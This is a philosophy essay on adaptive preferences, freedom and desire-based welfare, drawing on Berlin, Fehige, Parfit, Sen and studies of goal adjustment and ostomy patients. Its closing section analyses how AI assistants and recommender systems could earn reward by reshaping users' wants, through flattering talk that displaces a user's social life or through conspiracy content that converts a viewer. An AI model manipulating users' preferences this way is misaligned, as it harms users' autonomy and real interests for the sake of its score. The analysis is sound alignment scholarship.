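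Even so, Christman's test gives the official little excuse for forcing Vera to do anything. Putting her on a train out of the country would not give her a desire formed by a process she accepts. He could instead open the border and let in foreign newspapers, without knowing which of the four citizens has an autonomous desire. If Pavel really wants to stay, an open border does him little harm. If the official keeps the border closed because everyone seems content, he may be wrong about Vera and Tomas.

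Cudd sees the same dilemma. The choices that oppressed people make are still their choices, and in trying to get them to want something else, she says, "we seem to have to replace their choice with our judgment." She therefore recommends starting with institutional changes that give people better options without violating anyone's rights, and with education that includes vivid examples of people who overcame traditional barriers. Beyond that, she would allow people to argue about ways of life that seem deformed by oppression, but not to choose for others, because nobody can be certain which life is best for someone else.

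Cudd's position is less neutral than Christman's, however. She follows Mill in thinking that autonomous people prefer higher pleasures, such as intellectual and creative ones, to lower ones. Someone who has had every opportunity and still prefers watching television to learning the violin would pass Christman's test, but Cudd has some reason to doubt that this person is fully autonomous. Her view therefore lets the official question people's autonomy because of what they prefer, which Christman tried to prevent.

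Even the gentle remedies have drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a state which wants people to form their desires freely may use taxes to subsidise a variety of activities. Some of those taxes fall on the people whose desires it doubts were freely formed, and they might have preferred to spend the money differently. Some liberals therefore think the state should respect adults by taking their choices at face value, regardless of how they came by their desires. Some of them make an exception for schools, which can teach children to reflect before their desires have settled, but others object that parents have a right to decide how to educate their children.

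## Does the objection also defeat desire-based accounts of welfare?

Berlin granted that giving up a blocked desire may make a person happier, and denied only that it adds to their political freedom. But a similar objection threatens the *desire-satisfaction theory of welfare*, the view that a life goes well for a person to the extent that their desires are satisfied. On this theory, the prisoner seems to improve her life by no longer wanting to leave, and the warden seems to do her a favour if he causes this change.

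Berlin's argument about freedom doesn't carry over directly to welfare. It relies on the premise that nobody can free themselves from an obstacle merely by adapting to it. The matching premise about welfare, that nobody can make themselves better off in this way, is much harder to believe. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke gives the example of Ann, a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons could improve. Zinke thinks Ann's parents should try to interest her in painting or sport, or perhaps introduce her to punk. If Ann takes up painting and forgets about becoming a pop star, it would be strange to insist that she is no better off.

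A more modest premise is that giving up a desire does a person less good than satisfying it. Ann may be better off painting than failing auditions, but she might have been better off still as a star. Even this premise has exceptions, since a smoker usually gains more by losing the craving than by having another cigarette. But it is plausible enough to test the theory against, and whether the theory passes depends on how it adds up satisfied and frustrated desires.

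### Four ways of adding up

Suppose a woman has ten equally strong desires, six satisfied and four frustrated. She can either drop the four frustrated desires or satisfy them.

| Rule | Now | If she drops the four | If she satisfies the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share satisfied | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Number frustrated (lower is better) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisfied minus frustrated | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Number satisfied | 6 | 6 | 10 |

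If we measure her welfare by the share of her desires that are satisfied, or only by the number that are frustrated, dropping the four desires does her as much good as satisfying them. If we subtract the frustrated desires from the satisfied ones, dropping the four does her half as much good as satisfying them, because it removes four frustrated desires but adds no satisfied ones. If we count only satisfied desires, dropping the four does her no good.

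The share of desires satisfied is probably closest to what people mean when they say that someone has everything she wants, but it is hard to defend as a measure of welfare. A man who wants only a cup of tea, and has one, would be as well off as a man with a hundred satisfied desires and no frustrated ones. A sage with no desires would have no score, because the share is undefined when there are no desires to count.

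Most desire theorists count unfulfilled desires against a person's welfare. According to Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the simplest version of the theory holds that getting what one wants is good in itself and not getting it is bad in itself, and most defenders agree that stronger desires count for more. Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, calls such theories *summative*. They assign each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, according to its strength, and add up the numbers.

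A summative theorist can therefore agree with Berlin that cutting off a wounded leg is a poor substitute for healing it. But suppose the woman in the table replaces the four desires she dropped with equally strong desires for things she already has. She now has ten satisfied desires and no frustrated ones, and by all four rules this is exactly as good as getting what she originally wanted. The prisoner in year six is more like this, since she has lost the wish to leave and also wants to stay. Subtraction therefore answers Berlin's objection when a person only extinguishes a desire, but not when she learns to want what she has.

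### Kate and the red tree

Perhaps the mistake is to treat a satisfied desire as a gain. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Christoph Fehige (1998) argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. On this view, which he calls *antifrustrationism*, only frustrations count, so he accepts that eliminating a desire is as good as satisfying it.

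Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, quotes Fehige's example of Kate. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red, then give Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Her wish is satisfied as soon as she has it, but Fehige doubts that we have done her a favour. If she already had six satisfied desires and four frustrated ones, the pill would raise her share of satisfied desires from 60 to about 64 per cent and her score on either of the last two rules by one. Only the rule that counts frustrated desires fits Fehige's doubt, because Kate still has four.

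The philosopher Peter Singer compares the view to a ledger. Creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit, and satisfying it cancels the debit without putting the person in credit. Thirst fits this quite well. A man who gets thirsty and then drinks doesn't seem better off than a man who was never thirsty, unless he enjoyed the drink. The ledger also explains why it would be bad for Kate if somebody repainted the tree green after she took the pill, even though the pill did her no good.

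Antifrustrationism also supports the common view that people ought not to create a child who will be miserable but have no duty to create one who will be happy. If frustrated desires are bad and satisfied ones neutral, the miserable child's many frustrations count against creating it, while the happy child's satisfactions don't count in favour.

However, the happy child will also have some frustrated desires. Antifrustrationism implies that a life with ten thousand satisfied desires and one frustrated desire is worse for the person than never having existed, and that even a perfectly satisfied life would be no better than not existing. Fehige accepts this, but Dietz expects many people will be reluctant to do so. This is the welfare version of Berlin's reductio about suicide, and the claim that a dead person is as well off as anyone could be is not much easier to believe than the claim that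 a dead person is free.

The view also makes it hard to explain why death is usually bad for people who would have had good lives. Dietz mentions a newborn infant, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover, who may have no strong desires about their distant future. If they live, they will come to want many things and get a lot of them. They would seem to miss something by dying, but if satisfied desires add nothing, dying would only spare them some frustration.

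Kate's example may also be weaker than it looks, because she wishes for something that has nothing to do with her. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. Parfit thinks it implausible that the recovery makes his own life go better, and concludes that only desires about one's own life count. If he is right, the colour of the tree does not affect Kate's welfare, however she came to care about it.

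In a fairer example, Kate takes a pill that makes her love the novels already on her shelves. She then spends her evenings reading with great pleasure, and most people would say that the pill did her good. The benefit might come from the pleasure rather than the satisfied desire, and Fehige could say that she had no need of the novels before. But Heathwood (2020) makes a similar point in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone's Life Go Best”* about getting a friend to try a food that she comes to crave and can easily get. People often do this for each other and consider it a kindness.

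### An injection every morning

Parfit's best-known example against summative theories seems to support Fehige. Knowing that you accept such a theory, Parfit offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't painful unless you leave it unsatisfied for an hour, after which it becomes very painful. The injection isn't pleasant. Parfit will supply as much of the drug as you need, and you will otherwise live as you do now.

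You would presumably rather not be an addict, and you might go on regretting it, but that is one fairly mild desire. Suppose its frustration counts for minus 100 over your whole life, while each morning's injection counts for plus 10. By the end of the first year you would be 3,550 ahead. On a summative theory, Parfit has therefore done you a great deal of good, which he finds implausible. Counting only frustrations gives the answer he wants, because the drug has added one frustrated desire to your life and the injections no longer count in its favor.

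The obvious repair is to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because it would imply that agony isn't bad for the person suffering it. Someone in agony very strongly wants not to be in that state, but would prefer not to have this desire, because without it the state would not be painful.

Parfit's solution is to count only *global* desires, which concern one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Your preference not to be an addict is global, whereas your wish for an injection this morning is local. You took all such mornings into account when you decided you would rather not be an addict, so there is no reason to count each morning's wish again.

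Heathwood, who defends summative theories, finds the distinction between global and other desires obscure. Few desires seem bigger than Parfit's hope of becoming a philosopher, but that hope isn't about his whole life. You could also consider this morning's injection as a whole, and then your wish for it would be global too.

Heathwood also doubts that the example is coherent. You very much want the injection, you know when you are getting it, and you still want it while it is happening. Parfit holds that whatever a person wants to experience counts as pleasant for them, so he can't also say that the injection is not pleasant. If it is pleasant and harmless, Heathwood thinks calling it an addiction is misleading, and that it is more like craving coffee every morning and always having some in the kitchen. You do still wish you weren't hooked, but a person with a severe religious upbringing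 may also wish she didn't enjoy certain innocent pleasures, and it would probably be best for her to lose that global wish and keep the pleasures.

This is a fair reply to the example as Parfit tells it, although a desire can feel more like a nuisance than like looking forward to coffee. Global desires would be little help with adaptation anyway. The addict regrets his addiction, so he has a global desire that conflicts with his local ones. But the prisoner in year six may have looked back over her whole time in prison and decided that she likes it there, and Christman's woman whose culture taught her to serve her husband may have a firm view about what her entire life should be like. If the adaptation has gone far enough, the global desires will have changed along with the local ones.

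### A machine for wanting what happens

Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*, imagines the extreme case, in which neuroscientists have built a machine that alters your brain so that you want everything that happens. You go back to your ordinary life and nothing frustrates you again. Since you approve of everything, you lose any motive to change anything and sink into lethargy.

All four rules imply that anyone with a frustrated desire should use the machine. It raises the share of her desires that are satisfied to 100 per cent, reduces the number of frustrated desires to zero, and gives her as many satisfied desires as anyone could have. A person too lethargic to eat might die before she had many satisfied desires, but someone could feed her. Zinke describes a similar device, which would make a person strongly want the last dinosaur to have died on a Tuesday, if that is when it died.

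One might object that people don't want anyone to interfere with their desires, but Zinke replies that the machine could change that preference first. Another suggestion is that people should change their desires only in ways that fit with the rest of what they want. *The Desire Machine* rejects this rule because it forbids some good changes and allows some bad ones. An adult was right to acquire her desires, even though they are hardly a coherent extension of the ones she had at five. Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia, on the other hand, fitted his other desires.

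A more natural version of the theory would have us satisfy the desires people already have, not give them new ones. The British political philosopher Brian Barry said that we could favour satisfying desires while being neutral about creating satisfied ones. Dietz calls this the *reactive* view. It would condemn both the warden and the desire machine, and it seems to capture what first attracted many people to desire theories, that they start from what a person cares about.

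Dietz argues that it is very hard to turn this thought into a theory of welfare. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, the medieval French epic. The hypnosis may have done her no good. But now that she wants the book, it seems good for her to get it, and a friend who knew about the hypnosis in advance would do her a kindness by ordering a copy. So satisfying the new desire has to count toward her welfare. But then a hypnotist who gives her first the desire and then the book has apparently added something good to her life.

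We could judge every life a person might lead by the desires she actually has. Heathwood illustrates the problem with this using an example. An eccentric billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeal to you, along with a pill that will make you want them all. Which life is better for you then depends on which one you choose. If you refuse, we judge the new life by your present desires, and it would have been worse for you. If you accept, we judge both lives by the desires the pill gave you, and the new life is better.

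Dietz also considers letting whether a desire counts depend on who is judging. A desire would not count for somebody deciding whether to create it, but it would count for everyone else. A warden deciding whether to show the films could not count the prisoner's future contentment as a benefit, but he could count it once he had shown them. The librarian, who had no say in the matter, could count it from the start. Dietz seems right to find it bizarre that how well a person's life goes should vary with who is judging it and when.

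Heathwood accepts that the billionaire's offer would give him a better life, but says he would still turn it down. He doesn't think this is irrational, because a theory of welfare does not by itself determine what people should choose. Dietz is unconvinced by this kind of reply. He discusses an example that the philosopher Dale Dorsey adapted from Arneson, in which a man with Olympic ambitions could take a pill that would make him content to be passable at shuffleboard. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be a terrible tragedy even if it left the man better off. Dietz replies that anyone who finds it a tragedy surely thinks it would leave him worse off.

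So a desire theorist who subtracts frustrated desires from satisfied ones can answer the objection about desires that people simply drop. When people replace old desires with new ones, the theory has to count the change as an improvement. Whether that refutes the theory depends on how sure one is about cases like the shuffleboard player, and most people are less sure about him than about whether the prisoner's door is locked.

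### People who have learned to want little

Amartya Sen argued in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) that people who live with deprivation for a long time take pleasure in small mercies and learn not to want what they have no chance of getting, because they could hardly carry on otherwise. His examples include a hopeless beggar, a landless labourer and a dominated housewife. Anyone who judged their welfare by how well their desires were satisfied would conclude that they were doing fairly well.

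Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the worst of the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although Sen thought the widows were, if anything, in worse condition. This is evidence about what people believed and reported, not directly about what they wanted. A widow who thought she was well may still have wanted to be healthy. If she was ill, that desire was frustrated whether she knew it or not, and a desire theory would count her as badly off. The survey is a stronger objection to measuring welfare by asking people how they feel than to desire theories.

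Sen's objection is stronger where people have lost the desire itself. Suppose the labourer wants three things and has all of them, while his landlord wants twenty things and has fourteen. The labourer is better off if we measure welfare by the share of desires satisfied (100 per cent to 70) or by the number frustrated (none to six). The landlord is better off if we subtract frustrated desires from satisfied ones (eight to three) or count only the satisfied ones (fourteen to three). So the objection does most damage to the first two measures, on which giving up all of one's frustrated desires is as good as satisfying them.

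A theorist who subtracts can also say that the labourer would be better off with land, although he has stopped wanting any. Parfit holds that we should consider the desires a person would have in each life open to him. If the labourer had land, he would want more things and get more of them, and his life would therefore be better for him than his current one, even if he is perfectly glad to be living as he does now.

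This answers much but not all of Sen's objection. Desires also differ in strength, and a man with very little may care intensely about what he has. If each of the labourer's three desires is four times as strong as any of the landlord's, he scores twelve and the landlord scores eight. He also might not score higher if he had land, since he might come to want things as faintly as the landlord does.

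Some desire theorists would rather restrict which desires count. One proposal is to count only those people would have if they were well informed. Arneson, in a 1989 definition that Zinke quotes, describes these as the preferences a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. This helps when the problem is ignorance. A widow who doesn't know that a doctor could cure her breathlessness would probably want treatment if she did. But the labourer can see the landlord's house from the field, and he stopped wanting a house like it because the desire was painful and useless. He could know every relevant fact and still not want one.

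Another proposal is to exclude desires that are adapted or otherwise not autonomous. It is difficult to say which desires those are, and Dietz objects that satisfying even a desire with a bad history seems to be worth something to the person, as with the hypnotised woman and her book. The restriction could also be quite harsh for the poor. Suppose a destitute woman has learned to hope for nothing grander than a second cooking pot. If this desire doesn't count because poverty shaped it, then giving her the pot does her no good. Sen worried that people like her want too little, and disregarding the few desires they have doesn't address that worry.

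### Accepting that adaptation can be good

Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many of the preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes these from preferences not worth pursuing by asking whether the person endorses them on reflection. For example, a pianist who can no longer perform after injuring her hand might take up composing and, ten years later, not want to go back. Her preference for composing is clearly adaptive, but it would be insulting to tell her that a good premiere fails to benefit her because she wants it only as a result of her injury.

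Ann's case is similar, as are many others in which no alternative was ever going to be available. Whether people feel better after such a change is an empirical question, but a theory of welfare should at least allow that they might.

Bruckner's test works less well for a widow who has always believed that women should eat last and still believes it after thinking it over. She endorses her preference for a small share of the food. Bruckner could say that she has not reflected enough on how she came to have that preference, but then his view faces the same difficulties as Christman's.

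*Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* suggests a way to accept such preferences without letting a government take advantage of them. It argues that Sen, Elster and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum overlook the case for adapting, and that an adapted preference may be autonomous and carry authority for the person who holds it. But it also gives reasons to be cautious about the role of these preferences in politics. For example, a ministry deciding where to build clinics shouldn't conclude that a village doesn't need one because nobody there has asked for it. The villagers' low expectations may be a sensible way of coping without a clinic, and that is a poor reason not to build one.

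Zinke proposes a rule that would fit many of these cases, which is to change people's existing preferences only if satisfying them is impossible. Under this rule, Ann's parents should buy the paints and the ministry should build the clinic. But Zinke doubts that preference satisfaction alone can justify the rule, since changing a preference may produce as much satisfaction as meeting it, at lower cost. The justification seems to come from autonomy, or from the idea that people should form their own preferences. A desire theorist can accept those values, but only by giving up the claim that satisfied desires are all that matters.

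### Giving up the theory

Arneson eventually abandoned the desire theory. His 2006 essay "Desire Formation and Human Good" opens with Catherine and Heathcliff in *Wuthering Heights*, whose love for each other wrecks several lives, including their own. If the good life consisted in satisfied desires, someone like Heathcliff should cultivate desires that are easier to satisfy, whatever they were for. Arneson thinks people should instead form desires that lead them towards things worth having. He defends an *objective list* theory, on which some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

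An objective list theorist can still recommend adaptation. If Heathcliff can't have Catherine, he would do well to want friendship or useful work, which are also worth having, but not to want the last dinosaur to have died on a Tuesday. So whether an adaptation is good depends on what the person comes to want. This seems right about both the pianist and the widow, who has learned to do without enough to eat.

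Forrester would give up less of the desire-based account. *The Desire Machine* proposes that satisfied desires still make a life go well, but that they count for more when they are more *fitting*, meaning that their objects are more desirable for that person. Four satisfied desires with a weight of 0.9 would then be worth more than thirty with a weight of 0.1. The desire machine leaves people wanting all the injustice in the world, and on this view satisfying that desire does them little or no good. It is less clear that the proposal can deal with the prisoner. Her wish to stay locked up may not be very fitting, but her job in the library and her friend in the next cell are good things to want.

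An objective list theory handles the prisoner's case more easily. Parfit suggests that the list of things that are bad for people might include being deprived of liberty, being deceived and being manipulated. On that view, the locked door still makes the prisoner's life worse in year six, although she no longer minds it. This conclusion needs a further claim about the value of liberty, because Berlin argued only that she is still unfree.

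It also has a drawback, because it allows something to be good for a person who doesn't care about it and never will. Parfit ends by suggesting a compromise, on which the best life consists in having things like knowledge, love and worthwhile activity while strongly wanting them. On this view, having these things without wanting them, or wanting them without having them, may have little or no value. If liberty is one of these things, a pardon in year six would do the prisoner little good at first, because she wouldn't want her liberty. Her life would improve as she began to want it again.

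## Are people better off after giving up an unreachable goal?

Philosophers disagree about whether Ann is better off after giving up on becoming a pop star, but psychologists can ask people like her how they feel. Their studies of many people who had to abandon a goal because of illness, infertility or some other obstacle partly support Berlin's concession that wanting less may make a person happier. People who easily let go of blocked goals tend to be a little less distressed, but they don't seem to be more satisfied with their lives. People who find something else to pursue do tend to be more satisfied.

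### Letting go and starting again

Psychologists say that a person *disengages* from a goal when she withdraws her effort and commitment from it, and *re-engages* when she commits to another goal and pursues it. *The interpersonal benefits of goal adjustment capacities* treats these as two independent dimensions of personality, so someone can be good at one and bad at the other. Ann might stop going to auditions but take up nothing else, or she might take up painting while still sending out recordings of herself.

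Letting go of an unreachable goal spares a person repeated failure, and a new goal gives her something she might achieve. According to *Letting go or giving up?*, people who let go without taking up anything new report feeling lonely and empty. A researcher who measured only whether people had "moved on" would miss this.

Most researchers use a questionnaire called the Goal Adjustment Scale. People rate how easily they usually give up effort and commitment when they have to stop pursuing an important goal, and how readily they look for other goals. Each tendency gets its own score. *Adaptive self-regulation of unattainable goals* (2003) reports early studies of both tendencies in 115 undergraduates, 120 younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer.

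The scale measures what people say they generally do, which may differ from what they do about a particular goal. *Situational and Dispositional Goal Adjustment* (2013) compared the two in 103 women with metastatic breast cancer. Women who said they generally took up new goals tended to have done so since becoming ill. But women who said they generally let go of goals easily were no more likely than the others to have let go of the goals their cancer had disrupted.

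Disengaging is also not quite the same as losing a desire. The prisoner could stop filing appeals and still long to go home, or she could keep filing them, as a Stoic would, without minding how they turn out. Several theorists expect either combination to make people feel worse.

### What the two meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath (2020) combined 421 results from 31 samples, with a total of 7,241 people. Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, combined 1,421 results from 235 studies, including many on what leads people to adjust their goals. Both papers report correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

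| Correlation | 2020 meta-analysis | 2025 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Letting go and distress | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Letting go and well-being | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Taking up new goals and distress | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| Taking up new goals and well-being | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Distress here includes depression and anxiety, and well-being includes life satisfaction and positive mood. The two correlations between letting go and well-being are too close to zero to be evidence of a relationship.

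These are small effects. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.12 means that about 54 in every 100 people who are better than average at letting go are less distressed than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. For new goals and well-being, the figure is about 58 in 100. The later meta-analysis presumably includes many of the same studies as the earlier one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

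Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether letting go makes people cheerful or cheerful people are more likely to let go. About 36 per cent of the studies in the 2025 review followed people over time or ran an experiment. In these studies, letting go still had a correlation of −0.12 with distress, based on 34 results from 3,577 people. Taking up new goals had a correlation of −0.17 with distress and 0.29 with well-being, though the well-being figure is based on only 13 results from 1,391 people.

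This makes it more likely that people adjust their goals before they feel better. But following people over time doesn't rule out other explanations, such as a supportive family that both helps a person find new goals and makes her happier. Cause and effect may also run in both directions. Riddell and colleagues list positive mood both as one of the things that lead people to take up new goals (a correlation of 0.37) and as one of the results (0.30). Haase (2021) also considers whether happier people are better at taking up new goals, a question researchers had hardly examined.

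Riddell and colleagues rate the overall quality of the evidence as low to moderate. The studies rely on one-off surveys, their results differ a good deal, and researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished.

### When letting go helps less

The averages hide some large differences between groups. In Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath's data, people who let go easily generally had fewer depressive symptoms, but slightly more in samples at risk of depression. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* reports that people who scored high on letting go had less positive mood, lower self-esteem and less confidence in their abilities. Perhaps some people let go easily because nothing seems worth the effort, and the scale can't distinguish them from people who have wisely accepted a loss.

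Among cancer patients, letting go seems to matter more than taking up new goals. *Long-term effects of goal disturbance and adjustment on well-being in cancer patients* reports that patients whose goals were more disrupted during treatment had a lower quality of life, but this relationship was about half as steep for those who let go easily (a slope of −1.68, against −3.27 for those who did not). A tendency to take up new goals made no significant difference to the relationship, possibly because few people have the energy for new projects during cancer treatment.

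Having children is closer to the kind of goal that people find hard to replace. In *Self-Regulation and Wellbeing When Facing a Blocked Parenthood Goal*, Mesquita da Silva, Boivin and Gameiro (2016) screened 4,977 papers and found only six usable studies. Only two of their eight meta-analyses gave significant results. People whose goal was more severely blocked had worse moods, and people who took up other goals had better ones. None of the analyses showed a significant benefit from simply letting go of the goal.

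A person can take up a new goal only if one is available. The prisoner could turn to her library job because the warden let her have it. *You have to let go sometimes* describes an experiment by Aspinwall and Richter in which people high in optimism gave up on unsolvable anagrams sooner if they had another task to turn to. If people generally behave like this, a ruler who wants contented subjects has to leave them some options. Even the peace of mind that Berlin was willing to concede may depend on having them.

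### Patients who knew it was permanent

After a colostomy or ileostomy, the bowel empties through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. Surgeons can sometimes reconnect the bowel later, depending mostly on the patient's anatomy. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues therefore compared patients who had much the same disability but different prospects of recovery. They expected those with no prospect of recovery to end up happier.

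The study followed 71 patients at the University of Michigan, 41 with reversible operations and 30 with permanent ones. The patients filled in surveys one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital. They rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 and placed themselves on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best).

| | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
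| Life satisfaction, reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Ladder, permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Ladder, reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The permanent patients improved on both measures. The reversible patients' scores fell, but the drop was small enough to have been chance. Symptoms don't explain the difference, since both groups found theirs about equally bothersome.

Smith and colleagues suggest several ways hope could make it harder to adapt. Admitting a loss hurts, so people may put it off until they have no alternative. They may not want to spend effort getting used to something that will soon be over. Uncertainty makes it harder to see anything good in the situation, and the thought of a better future makes the present look worse. Peter Ubel, one of the researchers, told Time that "hope has a dark side" because it can make people put off getting on with their lives.

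This is plausible, but the study is small and the patients who remained at the end may not be typical. Only 33 gave usable answers at both one week and six months, 19 with permanent stomas and 14 with reversible ones. Thirteen of the others had already had their operation reversed by the last survey, and the researchers left out any scores from after a reversal. So the reversible patients still in the sample were the ones still waiting. *Patient-Reported Trajectories After Intestinal Stoma Formation* (Carannante, Rizzini and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons at a Rome hospital generally consider a reversal from about twelve weeks, depending on the patient's recovery and other treatment. Someone still waiting at six months may have had complications or a disappointing appointment, and either could lower her score even if hope had no effect. The researchers found that patients who dropped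 out had started with similar scores, but this doesn't show that the ones who stayed had an ordinary wait.

Later studies have mixed results. Lupo, Rubbi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 189 Italians in *Quality of Life and Psychophysical Consequences in Individuals with Intestinal Stoma*. The 124 with permanent openings reported a higher quality of life than the 65 with temporary ones. But the researchers recruited through patient associations and Facebook groups and questioned people only once, so those with permanent openings may have had longer to get used to them. *Quality of Life of Vietnamese Ostomy Patients* reports no significant difference between 74 patients with temporary openings and 13 with permanent ones.

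In *Associations Between Ostomy Creation and Health‐Related Quality of Life*, Lau, Ng and colleagues (2025) followed 240 people with colorectal cancer in Singapore for a year, 91 of whom had an ostomy. Patients with permanent ostomies tended to do slightly worse than those with temporary ones at most points. But few patients had permanent ostomies, and the questionnaire mainly covered symptoms and daily functioning, so this isn't a direct test of the Michigan result. Carannante and colleagues' 23 patients, all with temporary ostomies, rated their overall quality of life at a median of 5 out of 10 after two weeks and again after six months, although their answers about living with the bag improved. The unchanged rating fits the idea that people who are waiting don't adapt, but the study had no permanent comparison group.

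### Telling people that a door is locked

If Smith and colleagues are right about hope, a surgeon could tell a patient that her reversible colostomy is permanent, and in six months she might be more than a point higher on the ladder than if she had known the truth. The warden could also falsely tell the prisoner that she has no appeals left. She might then stop hoping and settle in sooner, but never file the appeal that would have freed her.

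The Michigan study doesn't support lying of this kind, even if happiness is all that matters. The researchers left out scores from after a reversal, so they compared patients who had no hope of a reversal with patients who were still waiting for one, not with patients who had had one. Smith and colleagues themselves say it would probably not make sense for doctors to recommend a permanent operation when a temporary one is possible.

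The patient could still have the operation if she asked a surgeon willing to do it, so by Berlin's test the option may still be open, although the lie leaves her no reason to pursue it. Pettit counts misrepresenting an option as interference, so he can more easily say that the surgeon who lied has made her less free.

Smith and colleagues worry more about the opposite lie, in which doctors give patients false hope. Doctors find good news easier to deliver, and some go along with hopes they don't share, for example about recovering from a spinal cord injury. If false hope keeps people from adapting, it may be less kind than it seems. So the study gives doctors a reason to be honest about a hopeless condition, but not to call a condition hopeless when it isn't.

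Often nobody knows whether a goal is out of reach. People who let go of goals more easily tend to make less progress towards them (a correlation of −0.13 in the 2025 meta-analysis). This is no loss if the goal was impossible, but it may be a large loss if the goal was achievable. Hugh Riddell told Curtin University that researchers still have to find out when people should change course "without giving up too early".

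### What a higher score can mean

None of these measures counts a person's options. A woman who could change jobs, move abroad or leave her husband gets the same life-satisfaction score as a woman who can do none of these things, if they are equally content. The permanent colostomy patients had lost an option the others still had, and they scored higher. These studies can therefore support the claim that the prisoner is less frustrated by year six, and perhaps that she is better off, but they have no bearing on whether she is freer.

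The scores are hard to interpret even as evidence about welfare, because a person's standards can adapt along with her desires. The top of the ladder is the best possible life for her. In year one, the prisoner might imagine being at home with her daughter and put herself at 2. By year six, the best life she can imagine might be a longer shift in the library, and she puts herself at 7. The higher score could mean that her life has improved or that she is comparing it with a lower standard. Sen had this kind of worry about the widows of Singur, and it applies equally to trials of companion chatbots that ask users how lonely they feel.

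Dismissing every high score for this reason would be a mistake. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that social scientists have treated getting used to misfortune too much like getting used to a smell, when it also involves judgement and ways of coping. A patient who has learned to manage the bag and found that her friends don't mind has good reason to rate her life more highly. People also don't always report that they have adapted. In two studies, Peeters, Smith and colleagues found that people with new disabilities expected their well-being to improve significantly but later reported little improvement.

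One way to check a rating is to ask people who have lived both with and without the condition. Some of the Michigan researchers did this in an earlier study and found that former colostomy patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. They suspected that the former patients were misremembering. Another possible explanation is that the current patients had got used to comparing their lives only with other lives with a colostomy.

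## Does an AI that reduces its users' unmet wants serve them?

Hospital patients can come to expect less from life without anybody trying to make them. An AI system might lower people's expectations because doing so improves its score. Recommender systems, which pick the next video or article, often learn from clicks, and companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Such a system can score well by getting people more of what they want or, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019, by changing what they want to something easier to supply. If changing people's wants earns more reward, training will tend to favour it, even if nobody intends this.

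Suppose Nadia has moved to a new city and has an AI assistant. Each Friday it can either try to arrange an evening with people she has met, which works 30 per cent of the time, or offer her a long talk with itself, which goes well 95 per cent of the time. She values an evening with people at 10 points and a good talk at 2. Trying to arrange an evening is therefore worth 0.30 × 10 = 3 points on average, and offering a talk is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9.

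After twenty Fridays of warm, flattering talk, she cares as much about the talks as she once did about the evenings. A Friday of talk is now worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points by her new wants, so by that measure shifting her wants was a great success. It is still worth only 1.9 by her original wants, which is less than the 3 she could have had. Even if she cared only half as much about the talks as she used to care about the evenings, a Friday of talk would score 4.75 by her new wants, which is still more than 3. An assistant scored only on how few of her wants go unmet could skip the talks altogether if it could get her to stop wanting company.

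### Whose wants should do the scoring?

Engineers usually describe a system that learns from reward as a Markov decision process, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the way of acting with the highest expected total reward. The reward function stays the same throughout, so the model can't represent Nadia's change of heart.

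*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) includes the user's state of mind, θ, in its model. θ covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function. An action can change θ as well as the situation. The same talk can earn 2 points under one θ and 10 under another, so somebody has to choose which θ's reward function to use.

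Write r(θ, t) for the score that a user in state of mind θ would give to what happens at step t. Over three steps, three of the possible totals are:

- *Real-time reward*: r(θ₁, 1) + r(θ₂, 2) + r(θ₃, 3)
- *Final reward*: r(θ₃, 1) + r(θ₃, 2) + r(θ₃, 3)
- *Initial reward*: r(θ₁, 1) + r(θ₁, 2) + r(θ₁, 3)

Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to using real-time reward, which judges each moment by what the person wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues show that this can reward a system for changing what the person wants, even though it seems fair. In their example, a man doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points for showing him one, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then gains 100 points for each new one. The second theory makes up the loss, and from the third onwards the system is ahead.

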